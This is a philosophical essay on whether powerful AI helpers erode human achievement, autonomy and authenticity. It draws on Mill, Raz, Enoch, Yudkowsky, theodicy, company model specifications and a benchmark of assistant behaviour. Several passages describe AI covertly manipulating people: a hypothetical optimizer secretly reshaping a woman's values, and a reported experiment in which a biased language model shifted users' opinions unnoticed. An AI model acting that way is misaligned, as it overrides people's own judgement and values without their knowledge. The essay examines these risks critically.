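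Scripter asks how large the loss is. Danaher and Nyholm's thesis can be read weakly, as saying that automation will create some achievement gaps, or strongly, as saying that it will leave fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. Scripter accepts the weak thesis but argues that Danaher and Nyholm have not established the strong one, because they count what automation removes and not what it adds.

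Scripter's main example is an app that helps doctors with diagnosis. A specialist who spent years learning to recognize skin cancers loses an advantage, but doctors in remote clinics can now save patients they would have lost. He calls this achievement spread: automating a subordinate task lets less skilled people do better at the main one. He also describes achievement swaps, in which automation frees people's time for other achievements. An economist told him that statistical software now does the difficult and tedious calculations, and economists spend the time on the conceptual side of statistical modelling.

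Swaps fit Bradford's account well, since the economist still puts thought and effort into something hard. Achievement spread is more doubtful. Scripter counts the extra lives saved as extra achievements because a valuable outcome came about that otherwise would not have. But a valuable outcome is only a product, and Bradford's reason for denying that a helicopter passenger has achieved anything also applies to a doctor who merely reads out the app's answer. Scripter anticipates this objection. He agrees that if a healer could cure any illness with a tap of her finger, her cures would not be achievements, but he says real doctors differ because treating and caring for patients remains difficult after the diagnosis is automatic. This is a good reply as long as treatment and care do remain difficult, and it implies that a doctor's achievement lies in the work the app leaves to her.

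Which reading is correct depends on how many demanding tasks machines take over and how many they leave or create, and Scripter says philosophy cannot settle this. Big Think reports that Nyholm is more pessimistic. He thinks generative AI is opening a "meaning gap" because people are handing over activities they once found meaningful and nothing equivalent is replacing them. His view is close to the strong thesis, and supporting it would require the kind of count that Scripter finds missing.

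*AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2026) separates creative products from creative approaches, and defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a field's expertise on a problem the field values. Using two cases from mathematics, Duede argues that computation can extend this creativity but that some uses of AI displace it, which may lessen the value of the pursuit. A mathematician who reduces a conjecture to a thousand cases and has a computer check them has still found the approach. If she instead types in the conjecture and receives a proof, she has a valuable product and may have shown good judgement in choosing the problem, but she did not find the proof.

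If the person who receives a result did not achieve it, perhaps the machine that supplied it did. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AlphaGo's victory over Lee has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement belongs to AlphaGo itself. The difficulty condition is an obstacle to this claim. Dunkle reads Bradford as treating effort as something a person feels, and it is not obvious that AlphaGo felt anything. If it did not, nobody achieved AlphaGo's winning moves, although its designers did achieve something by building a program that could find them.

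## Autonomy and authenticity as parts of a good life

If an algorithm plans a warehouse worker's route, she loses far less than she would if it planned her whole life, including her career, friends and opinions. Philosophers who count autonomy as an intrinsic good think a life planned this way would lack something even if the algorithm made every choice correctly.

### Mill's well-guided person

In the chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) titled "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", John Stuart Mill considers someone who lets the world choose his plan of life. Mill says such a person needs only an ape's gift for imitation. If he chose the plan himself, he would have to observe, foresee, weigh and decide, and then have the self-control to stick to his decision. Mill accepts that the imitator might find himself on a good path and out of harm's way without doing any of this, but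 asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

Mill gives several reasons for not simply following custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not suit the person following it. Even when a custom is good and suits someone, following it merely because it is the custom does not exercise their judgement, which improves only with use, as muscles do. A very capable optimizer could draw on far more experience than any tradition and tailor its advice to the individual, so only the last argument would apply to it. Even that argument is weaker if judgement matters only as a means of choosing well, because the optimizer would do the choosing and could keep people's minds in shape with other exercises, such as chess problems.

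But Mill thinks it matters what people are like, not only what they do. He imagines automatons in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. It would be a considerable loss, he says, to replace even the men and women of his own day with these automatons, though he thought those people were starved specimens of what human nature could produce. He compares human nature to a tree, which grows by its own inward forces, not to a machine built to a model.

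The automatons are not a close parallel, because they replace people, whereas the optimizer would only guide people. "Worth" is also ambiguous. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that someone could treat self-development as an ideal of excellence that makes a life more admirable without making it better for the person living it. Mill evidently believes self-development does both, since he calls individuality a principal ingredient of happiness, but his question about the guided man concerns only the man's worth.

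Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues more directly that autonomy makes a life better. His examples of people who lack it include someone who stumbles into a career and never comes to endorse it, and a cult member who unthinkingly follows the leader's detailed rules. Enoch thinks something valuable is missing from such lives, whatever else they contain. These people may well be unhappy too, so the examples do not isolate autonomy as Hooker's paired lives would. The woman who turns down her mother's choice of husband is a better test, since she cares more about choosing for herself than about choosing well. Enoch does not think every decision is like this, and he sees no loss of autonomy in letting an expert pick one's retirement plan.

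Wall, like Enoch, thinks that autonomy lies in how a person pursues other goods. So the way an optimizer supplies any of those goods affects how much autonomy the person has, and it cannot add autonomy separately, as it might add another friend.

### Raz's part author

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which is also shaped by circumstances outside her control. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner lists Raz's three conditions: the person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz distinguishes the capacity for autonomy, which these conditions secure, from success in using it. An optimizer could give someone the capacity, but she would still have to use it herself.

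To explain why options matter, Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit. In Wall's retelling, nobody pushed or tricked him and his mind works well, but he has only trivial choices and so cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall adds the case of someone who deliberates over several options and picks one, unaware that it was the only one open to her. Wall says that if she learned this, she would judge that her choice had lacked something, because autonomy depends partly on what she could have done if she had decided differently. An optimizer that predicted her decisions accurately could keep her in this position all her life without having to provide alternatives. She would lack something that autonomy requires even though she always got what she chose.

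An optimizer can't protect people's autonomy just by adding as many options as possible, because some options entice people away from plans they care about. Wall's extreme example is the song of the sirens. Someone may judge in advance that she would govern her life better without such an option, so an optimizer that aimed to protect her autonomy would sometimes leave it out. But leaving options out gives the optimizer a good deal of influence over what she does, which threatens her independence.

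Raz thinks of independence as a proper relation between people, not merely as having enough options. Wall thinks it matters less whether another person or bad luck closed an option, at least when judging how valuable the remaining options are. An optimizer can have power over someone without coercing or manipulating them, which is why theorists of domination object to the power itself.

Raz also holds that many different lives can go well by realizing different values, with no common scale to rank them. Wall, following Nozick, similarly assumes that objective goods have no uniquely correct ranking and no single best mix. If so, the weights in an optimizer's formula have no correct values, and there is no best life for it to find. The person can settle the matter by choosing, and Nozick thinks the pattern she chooses expresses her individuality. This is a reason to let her choose among these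 good lives even if she is a poor judge, since there is no right answer for her to miss. But it is not a reason against an optimizer that removes every other life from her options.

Raz would not always object to that. He says that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", and that removing bad options need not reduce its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that both claims are too strong. Enoch likewise sees value in people running their own lives when their decisions, and even their deepest commitments, are mistaken. If he is right, an optimizer that closes off a worthless pursuit takes something of value from the person who would have chosen it, even though she does something better instead.

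### The final say and one's own values

Enoch thinks people use "autonomy" for two values. One, which he calls sovereignty, is having the final say over some matter. The other, non-alienation, is living by one's deep commitments. The two usually go together, but Enoch separates them by imagining that he is on a diet for the sake of his health, the people he loves and the work he hopes to finish, and that he is weak-willed about cake.

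If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, the evening still fits his commitments, but he no longer has the final say. An optimizer could run someone's whole life the same way. It could ask her what she values most, then lock the cupboards, block the purchases and decline the invitations that conflict with her answer. She might then live closer to her values than anyone she knows, but without making any of the decisions herself.

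If he eats the dessert, he has had the final say, but he has acted against his commitments. An optimizer could bring this about too. Suppose it scores a point whenever someone gets what she chooses, and it learns that she chooses cake whenever cake is in sight, so it puts cake in front of her every evening. She is free to refuse each time, but by the end of the year her diet has failed. Enoch admits that clean cases of this second kind are harder to construct, perhaps because a person who keeps giving in to temptation does not seem fully in control either.

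An optimizer could reduce someone's autonomy even if it left her with the final say and a life that fits her values. This is Enoch's diagnosis of nudging. Suppose the customer who keeps kosher finds bacon hard to resist, so the cafeteria owner puts it on a low shelf. She could still easily take it, but she doesn't, as her own values require. According to Enoch, she kept to her values because of the shelf, not because the decision was hers. He compares her to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke, when the full achievement is to hit it through skill.

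Enoch asks what a good explanation of a choice would include, because every choice has countless causes and he cannot require that the person's own decision be the only one. If the bacon is on the low shelf merely because there was no room elsewhere, a good explanation will often leave out the shelf, and the customer's autonomy suffers less or not at all. The loss also comes in degrees, since a nudge that sways nearly everyone leaves less for the person's own decision to explain than one that sways a few. Enoch thinks some autonomy is lost even if a sign at the door announces the nudges, or if a man nudges himself by keeping his chocolate out of his own office. Whether a nudge is wrong is a separate question that depends on what the people involved owe each other. For example, someone who always waits until his partner has had a good dinner before discussing holidays may be failing to treat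 her as he should.

Enoch's account suggests that a more skilful optimizer would do more damage. Cafeteria owners rely on statistics about groups, and often nobody can tell whether a particular customer would have resisted the bacon anyway. An optimizer that could predict each individual would remove that doubt. Its arrangements would explain more of what people did, even if it never closed off an option or told a lie.

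The account has a weakness, because what belongs in a good explanation depends on what people already take for granted. Enoch allows a possible exception where everyone assumes that a lot of nudging is going on. This seems to imply, implausibly, that an optimizer could reduce the damage by nudging everybody constantly until nobody thought it worth mentioning. Enoch suggests that only contexts relevant to the person and her autonomy should count, but he says he is not sure exactly how to draw the line.

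### Where the values came from

So far we have treated the person's values as fixed, but the optimizer could also change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two families of conditions for autonomy. Competence conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the values a person acts on be her own. Mill had something like authenticity in mind when he wrote that a man whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. He complained that his contemporaries had no contrary inclinations to suppress when they followed custom, because it never occurred to them to want anything else.

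Harry Frankfurt's influential account of authenticity relies on desires about desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. For Frankfurt, a desire is truly hers if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the one she acts on. Gerald Dworkin also requires people to endorse their motives on reflection, and adds that others must not have manipulated that reflection. Critics reply that requiring endorsement excludes too much, since a person's faults can be authentically hers even if she disapproves of them. They also ask what makes a desire about a desire her own. If the answer is a further desire about that one, the same question arises again.

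John Christman and Alfred Mele think the answer depends on the person's history. In a 1991 paper, Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. That reflection must also be free of influences that impair it.

These theories have different implications for a case in which an optimizer first shapes a person's values and then satisfies them. Suppose an optimizer looks after the woman who loves climbing. Climbing is slow, dangerous and dependent on the weather, so it is easier to change what she wants. Over three years the optimizer adjusts what she reads, whom she meets and which of her remarks earn praise, until she loses interest in climbing and loves jigsaw puzzles. It then supplies more puzzles than she can finish. She is delighted, she picks every puzzle herself, and her life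 fits her values perfectly.

Suppose an optimizer has replaced a woman's love of climbing with a love of puzzles. A desire theory that counts only her present desires gives no grounds for objecting. Frankfurt's account gives grounds only if the optimizer has done a poor job, so that she loves puzzles but wishes she still loved climbing, and her desires conflict. If the optimizer has changed that wish too, she endorses her new life wholeheartedly, and on Frankfurt's account the love of puzzles is her own.

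Dworkin can object that the optimizer manipulated the reflection by which she endorses her life, and Raz can object that manipulation violates her independence. Christman can object that she would have resisted if she had noticed what was happening. He could not object this way if the optimizer had told her its plan and she had agreed, perhaps because a bad knee was about to end her climbing anyway. The timing of the question also matters, because a historical test needs the verdict of someone whose judgement the process has not altered. After three years, she may be grateful for the change because she now judges it by the values it gave her.

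Some philosophers do without such authenticity conditions. Bernard Berofsky equates autonomy with competence, so he would object only if the optimizer had made the woman worse at thinking critically. Marina Oshana requires freedom from severe constraint by others, so the woman's dependence on the optimizer would count against her autonomy even if she had chosen it freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement risks reserving the word "autonomous" for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. Garnett (2011), in *Taking the self out of self-rule*, rejects the search for a true self and proposes that people rule themselves when nobody else rules them. This account explains the case simply. The woman does not rule herself because the optimizer decided what she would care about, whether or not some deeper self would have preferred the mountains.

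Enoch approaches such cases through adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. The standard example is the fox who stops wanting the grapes once he finds he cannot reach them. Enoch argues that these preferences reduce autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them. Whether the climber is less autonomous would then depend on whether the optimizer wronged her by changing her in secret. It seems to have done so, but this means we must decide how others may morally treat her before we can judge her autonomy.

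Any objection must also allow for ordinary upbringing. Parents shape their children's values before the children can understand what is happening, and Mill himself thought that the young should learn from other people's experience. A parent who does this well leaves the child able to question those values later. The optimizer has an incentive to prevent such questioning, since a woman who began to question her love of puzzles might go back to wanting mountains.

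### Evidence from AI decision support

The puzzle story assumes that someone's outlook can change without her noticing. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) review evidence that AI systems can have this effect on people who use them to make decisions. They argue that such systems threaten users' competence and authenticity in the area where the systems help, even if users' autonomy elsewhere is unaffected.

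AI can threaten its users' competence because it often fails without any visible sign, so they cannot tell when to question it. By contrast, a radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows that the image will be poor. Users may also become less able to work without AI. In a study of students reviewing one another's work, AI prompts improved the feedback, but its quality fell when the researchers removed the prompts. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this is evidence of dependence, not of long-term loss of skill. They also accept that some losses are harmless, as when a programmer writes less code unaided but produces better software with help.

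For authenticity, they propose that a person must at least be able to notice that her values have shifted, since otherwise she cannot judge whether the change fits who she is. Their most striking evidence is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people used a language model biased towards one side to write posts about whether social media is good for society. Compared with a control group, they were more likely to argue for that side, and to favour it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it contradicted it. In another experiment, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people a biased AI assistant for classifying medical images, and the participants kept making the same errors when they later worked without it.

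Both experiments measured what people did soon after using the system, so they don't test Buijsman and colleagues' prediction that such influences add up over years to change someone's values. A view about social media is also very different from the deep commitments Enoch has in mind. But the first experiment does show that an assistant can change people's stated opinions without most of them noticing that it is biased. The optimizer in the puzzle story would need to do this for longer and about things that matter more.

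Buijsman and colleagues think better design can reduce both risks. To protect competence, they recommend giving people work of their own instead of asking them to check a machine's answers. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and a concern from either led to further tests. They detected more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the remaining radiologist kept practising the whole skill of reading scans.

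To protect authenticity, they suggest interruptions that prompt users to reflect, though they say these need more testing. They also want systems that adapt to a user's values so that the user does not drift towards the system's. Such a system would still need a way to identify those values. Inferring them from people's choices would give the wrong result for Enoch's dieter, who chooses cake but does not value it.

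## The view that a powerful helper must hold back

Suppose a designer solved that problem and built a helper that knew what the dieter values and never confused it with what he chooses. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that such a helper could still harm people by helping them too well. He is discussing a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, and he thinks it should often hold back so that what happens to people continues to depend on them.

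### How help can weaken people

Yudkowsky defines optimizing as steering the future towards outcomes one prefers. People live by their own strength when they do some of this steering themselves and can see, at least roughly, how their actions lead to results. Someone who helps them steers the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers do this badly enough that the person they help still has plenty to do. Even parents can't predict a child's future or control it in detail, but a superintelligence might be able to do both.

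One danger is that the helper steers so precisely that the outcome no longer depends on what the person chooses. Another is that people who fully trust the help stop trying. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. The child still has plenty to do but little pressure to do it, and some such children never become strong. He adds that others turn out fine, so upbringing is not the whole explanation.

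People stop trying when they believe they will be rescued, so a helper might lie, saying it will not rescue anyone and then doing so when things go badly. Yudkowsky remarks that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Secret help might keep people working hard, but the outcome would not depend on their work.

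### The gift of $250

To show how help can cut the link between choice and outcome, Yudkowsky imagines an extremely powerful AI that studies a woman's mind and circumstances and forecasts that she will make $999,750 if left alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she goes on to make $999,750 as forecast. The example raises the question of how much of this she did by her own strength.

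An optimist would say that she made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed 0.025 per cent. A sceptic would reply that if she had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the whole $1,000,000. The sceptic would conclude that her steering was an illusion, because she was going to end up with a million dollars either way.

The optimist can reply that the AI hands over $250 and leaves. If the woman then stays in bed, she will have $250, so the outcome does depend on her. The sceptic's answer relies on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being that predicts people almost perfectly offers you a closed box and a visible thousand dollars. It has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the thousand behind. Some people take just the closed box, reasoning that if they were going to take the thousand too, the being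 would have foreseen it and left the box empty. The sceptic reasons in the same way that if the woman were going to stay in bed, the AI would have foreseen it and given her a million dollars instead of $250.

Now suppose the AI has a policy of giving her $1,000,000 whatever she earns. She still makes $999,750, so she ends up with $1,999,750. The optimist asks sarcastically whether this AI, which gave her 4,000 times as much, has interfered with her life less. The sceptic says it has, because each dollar she earned left her a dollar richer than she would otherwise have been. But the sceptic would object if an AI gave her the same amount in order to bring her total to exactly $1,999,750.

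The following table extends the example to other amounts that the woman might earn, assuming that the AI always forecasts them correctly.

| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up to at least $1,000,000 | Total with a flat gift of $1,000,000 | Total if the AI aims at exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
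| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

If she earns $999,750, the AI does the same thing whether it follows the flat gift or the exact target. This alarms the optimist, because an AI that wants to help her must now worry about her total, its own actions and even the reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky's sceptic accepts this. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI cured it, but he does care whether he makes his own way in life. A helper should respect that preference even if it is awkward to satisfy.

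A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested a simpler condition, based on what the AI would have done if the woman had worked more or less hard. The table supports this, because the flat gift and the exact target differ only in the rows where she earns less. If she earns e dollars, the flat gift leaves her with e + 1,000,000, so each dollar she earns adds a dollar. The top-up leaves her with 1,000,000 or e, whichever is larger, so her earnings add nothing until they pass a million. The commenter's condition also explains why Yudkowsky's sceptic would not mind an AI that had only $250 to give, since that AI could not have made up the difference if she had stayed in bed.

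The woman who receives the $250 has still worked hard and competently, so on Bradford's account her achievement is intact. Her position is more like that of Wall's deliberator, who picks one of what seem to be several options without knowing that it was the only one open to her. Such precise help therefore reduces her control over her life even when it leaves her achievements intact. The AI in the example controls only her total, not whether she makes the money by opening a bakery or by selling insurance.

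### Better rules and no meddling

Yudkowsky's solution starts from the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. He had assumed it was mere respect for the past, which seemed foolish when later judges know more. A judge who decided each case by whatever ruling would have the best results might improve individual outcomes, but nobody could plan around the decisions.

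He makes a similar point about gravity. People pray to gods, but they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it has no exceptions. Instead, they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. He suggests that a superintelligence could give people a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use, and then leave them alone. He claims only that any alternative should be at least as good as this, not that this is the best possible form of help.

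In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he describes a superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it. But he says he would not program this vision into an AI, because its designers should not impose their ideals on everyone else. He would rather have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. If people turned out to want a more active helper, his preference for a quiet one would not override theirs.

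One reader doubted that the rules could be both better and simple. Gravity acts on mass, but the improvements people want concern complicated things such as injury and poverty. A rule that nobody may starve has to identify people, food and hunger, and enforcing it might take something close to a mind. Another commenter replied that a rule only needs to be predictable. Judges reason in complicated ways, but people can often predict their rulings because they reason in similar ways. This answer is reasonable for rules that resemble human judgement, though Yudkowsky admits that modern law is already too long for anyone to know.

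A further difficulty is that a superintelligence that could foresee what everyone would do under each set of rules would be choosing the future when it chose the rules. Under the reader's condition from the money example, the rules still leave the woman some control if she can reach a different outcome by acting differently, even if the superintelligence knows what she will do. They would leave her none if it had tailored them so that everything she might do led to the same outcome.

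### A god who could help and does not

Philosophers of religion have long debated the similar question of why an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow so much suffering. Some of their answers are arguments for holding back.

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), John Hick argues that critics picture God as someone building a comfortable cage for a pet. Hick thinks God made people unfinished and wants them to develop a good character. In his view, goodness that people acquire by facing real temptations and choosing well is more valuable than the same virtues would be if God had created people with them. Nozick's transformation machine could give people these virtues, but not a history of having developed them through their own choices.

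Hick also explains why God does not simply remove each harm. If he did, a murderer's bullets would turn to air, and a bank safe would refill itself after a robbery. Nobody would need courage or generosity because nobody could be in danger or in need. Nature would have no general laws for people to learn, since God would keep making exceptions. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection to meddling gods. Hick also thinks that God keeps his existence from being obvious so that people are free to respond to him or not, which is similar to Yudkowsky's worry about trust.

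But the need for stable laws does not show that we need the present ones. A world without malaria could be just as regular as ours, and its inhabitants could still learn physics and face danger at sea. Hick replies that if God removed the worst evils, the next worst would seem intolerable, and so on until nothing remained to be brave about. People do complain in this way, but it does not follow that there is no good place to stop. A climbing instructor can remove loose rocks from a practice cliff and still leave a difficult climb.

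Richard Swinburne puts more weight on responsibility for other people. In *Is There a God?* (1996), he compares God to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one. If the father watches constantly and steps in at the first mistake, the elder son does not really share in the work. The elder son's responsibility is serious only if the younger son can come to harm. In *The Existence of God* (1979), Swinburne says that critics who want God to rule out serious harm are asking for a "toy-world" in which people's choices make only a small difference.

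This adds to Yudkowsky's case, because the money example concerns only a woman's own fortune. A helper that guaranteed everyone's welfare would also leave people with little to do for one another. If a woman sat up with a sick friend, it would not affect whether the friend recovered, although the friend might still be glad of the company.

### When the price is too high

In Swinburne's example, the older son gains responsibility, but the younger son may be hurt and did not agree to suffer so that his brother's choices would matter. Swinburne replies that being of use to others is a good for the sufferer too, and that God, as the source of our lives, has rights over us like those of a parent, but greater. He accepts that God may use these rights only if each person's life is good overall, counting life after death if necessary.

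Many people think that no such good could justify some kinds of suffering. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov describes the torture of children and says that he would refuse a perfect world that depended on it. Marilyn McCord Adams (1989) calls an evil horrendous if it gives us reason to doubt that the life of someone who suffers or commits it could be worth living. A three-year-old who dies in pain has no chance to build character from the experience. William Rowe (1979) describes a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. Nobody knows about the fawn, so its suffering makes nobody braver or more responsible. Hick concedes that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them. He appeals to a life after death in which everyone's development continues. He also argues that the purpose of suffering must remain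 a mystery, because we would have no reason for compassion if we could see that all suffering served a purpose.

These replies do not apply to a machine or a state, because it did not create the people it looks after and cannot compensate them after death. Even someone who thinks Hick and Swinburne succeed in defending God should therefore expect much more help from a human-made optimizer.

The objection still allows the optimizer to leave some things to people. It is strongest for harms that end a person's life or destroy her ability to run it, since a helper that allows these in order to protect her control will usually leave her with less of it. It is weaker for setbacks she can recover from, such as a failed business or a rejected novel. It also matters who bears the risk, because a climber can accept danger to herself for the sake of the climb but can't accept it on behalf of patients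 waiting for a cure. So a helper might cure diseases and warn of avalanches while leaving people to climb mountains and write books themselves.

Rescue is harder to classify. A superintelligence that always held back would let a child drown whom it could easily save. It could instead adopt a stable rule of always rescuing people from death, much as a town has a fire brigade. People could plan around this rule, but they would also come to rely on it, which is the loss of pressure that worried Yudkowsky. Still, some children drowning seems worse than some people becoming careless. A separate question is whether a climb remains a real challenge when someone is sure to catch you.

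### What companies ask of their AI systems

Companies that build AI assistants already have to decide when a system should do something for a person and when it should leave the person to do it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. For example, if a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then try to fix it that way. Claude should also care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and avoid encouraging excessive reliance on itself. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on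 Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other support.

This is a weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's. Claude should normally deliver what people ask for, and Askell and colleagues warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They also hope that Claude will help defeat diseases and solve problems that humanity has failed to solve for generations, and they don't suggest that it should leave some of these for human scientists. Their view fits Yudkowsky's remark about cancer. But the test of reflection has a weakness, because someone who has relied on an assistant for years may endorse the reliance because of what it has done to her, like the woman whose optimizer taught her to love puzzles.

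OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five core values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a person who is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the person might regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI reasons that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own.

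That passage rules out acting on a forecast of a person's choice before she has made it, as Yudkowsky's AI does in the money example. But the Spec mostly lets users decide how much help they get. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a set of defaults, so a person who would rather have the answer than the lesson can presumably ask for it.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Combodied Agents* that the amount of help should depend on the task. An assistant could take over low-risk, reversible routine tasks almost completely, but it should explain, support or ask for consent where learning, health or major decisions are involved. In their example, an older person misses a dose of medicine. A robot could bring the pills, but the person may have forgotten them, be confused, or have refused them deliberately, and each case calls for a different response. The objection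 from suffering seemed to favour more intervention by the assistant as the stakes rise, whereas Ding and colleagues ask for more involvement from the person. The two are compatible if the assistant should prevent disasters that nobody chose but not overrule a refusal.

### What AI systems do

These documents describe what companies want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how AI assistants actually respond. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment, and they test six behaviours they think support it.

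For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 imaginary user messages. The researchers had a model grade these for quality, kept the best 2,000 and selected 500 that covered a wide range of topics. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each assistant's replies. Every reply started with ten points and lost some for each listed fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling, but asks not to be told the explanation directly. An assistant that asked a guiding question and suggested an experiment scored ten, while one that explained the answer scored zero.

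The table gives average scores for 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, as percentages of the maximum.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helping a user act on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, without steering them towards money or other conventional benefits | 42.1 | 14.5–66.9 |
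| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message without being asked | 39.6 | 12.6–85.3 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who asks the assistant to make it | 39.2 | 2.1–80.5 |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a user who wants to work out an answer | 33.5 | 8.9–62.0 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser, and explaining the risks | 33.0 | 9.2–93.5 |
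| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user has left out | 24.2 | 0.0–81.4 |

Newer models were not consistently better. Most of the latest ones asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, yet they were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on general improvements in AI to produce these behaviours. The scores predate the January 2026 constitution and the October 2026 Model Spec, so they can't reflect any effect of either document.

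The scoring also relies on a model, o3. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, o3's scores agreed moderately well with their average (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than individual people's scores agreed with the average of the others (0.32). That suggests o3 is a fair stand-in for ordinary readers, but those readers disagreed a good deal about what supports agency. Each test also covers only a single message and reply, whereas dependence develops over months.

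Only some of the tests concern holding back in Yudkowsky's sense. The statistics student asked not to be told the answer, so an assistant that gives it has also ignored an instruction. The tests of important decisions are closer to what Yudkowsky means, because the user asks the assistant to decide, citing reasons such as stress. Assistants typically hesitated and then recommended a decision anyway. Sturgeon and colleagues penalize this because they think that current models are not reliable enough to make such decisions and that users should be the source of their own actions. As models become more reliable, the first reason will weaken, and the case for leaving the decision to the user will depend on the second.

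## Writing a person's own authorship into the objective

A more optimistic reply to the numbered argument is that a complete list of goods works as an objective if it specifies how each good must come about. For example, it would list "having climbed the mountain" instead of "being on the summit". On this view, the helper need not hold back from anything its objective favours, because a well-written objective already favours leaving the climb to the climber.

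### Outcomes that include the process

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In his example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host steered him into it, but if he has to choose, he takes a plainer one because grabbing the best chair would be rude. Someone who looks only at which chair he ends up in will think he is inconsistent.

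Sen calls the final arrangement of guests and chairs the culmination outcome, and that arrangement together with the process that led to it the comprehensive outcome. The guest's ranking of comprehensive outcomes is stable. He most prefers being put in the good chair, then choosing the plain chair, then grabbing the good one, and he always takes the best available option. Sen concludes that maximization can accommodate such preferences, although they violate some regularities that standard models of choice assume.

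The guest would rather someone else did the choosing, and a climber would rather do the climbing herself. Comprehensive outcomes can describe both preferences. One worry is that if an outcome can include anything, then any behaviour maximizes something, and saying that a person maximizes is uninformative. This is a problem for a theory meant to explain what people do. It matters less to a designer, who writes the objective before the optimizer acts and has to say which parts of the process count. Sen's distinction lets the designer include the climbing in the objective, but it does not help define what counts as climbing.

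### The mountain as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a task by assigning numbers, called rewards, to what happens, and the machine learns to act in ways that earn a high total. Suppose the machine can carry the woman up the mountain, train her or leave her alone. As before, training gives her a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top. Without it, she has a 30 per cent chance.

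| What the machine does | Chance that she reaches the summit | Expected score if any arrival counts for 10 | Expected score if only a climb counts for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries her | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Trains her | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Leaves her alone | 30% | 3 | 3 |

If the reward depends only on where she ends up, the machine will carry her, and giving the summit a larger weight will not change this. To get the last column, the designer has to split the summit into two states, one where she climbed it and one where the machine carried her. These states have the same rock and the same view, and differ only in a record of who did the work.

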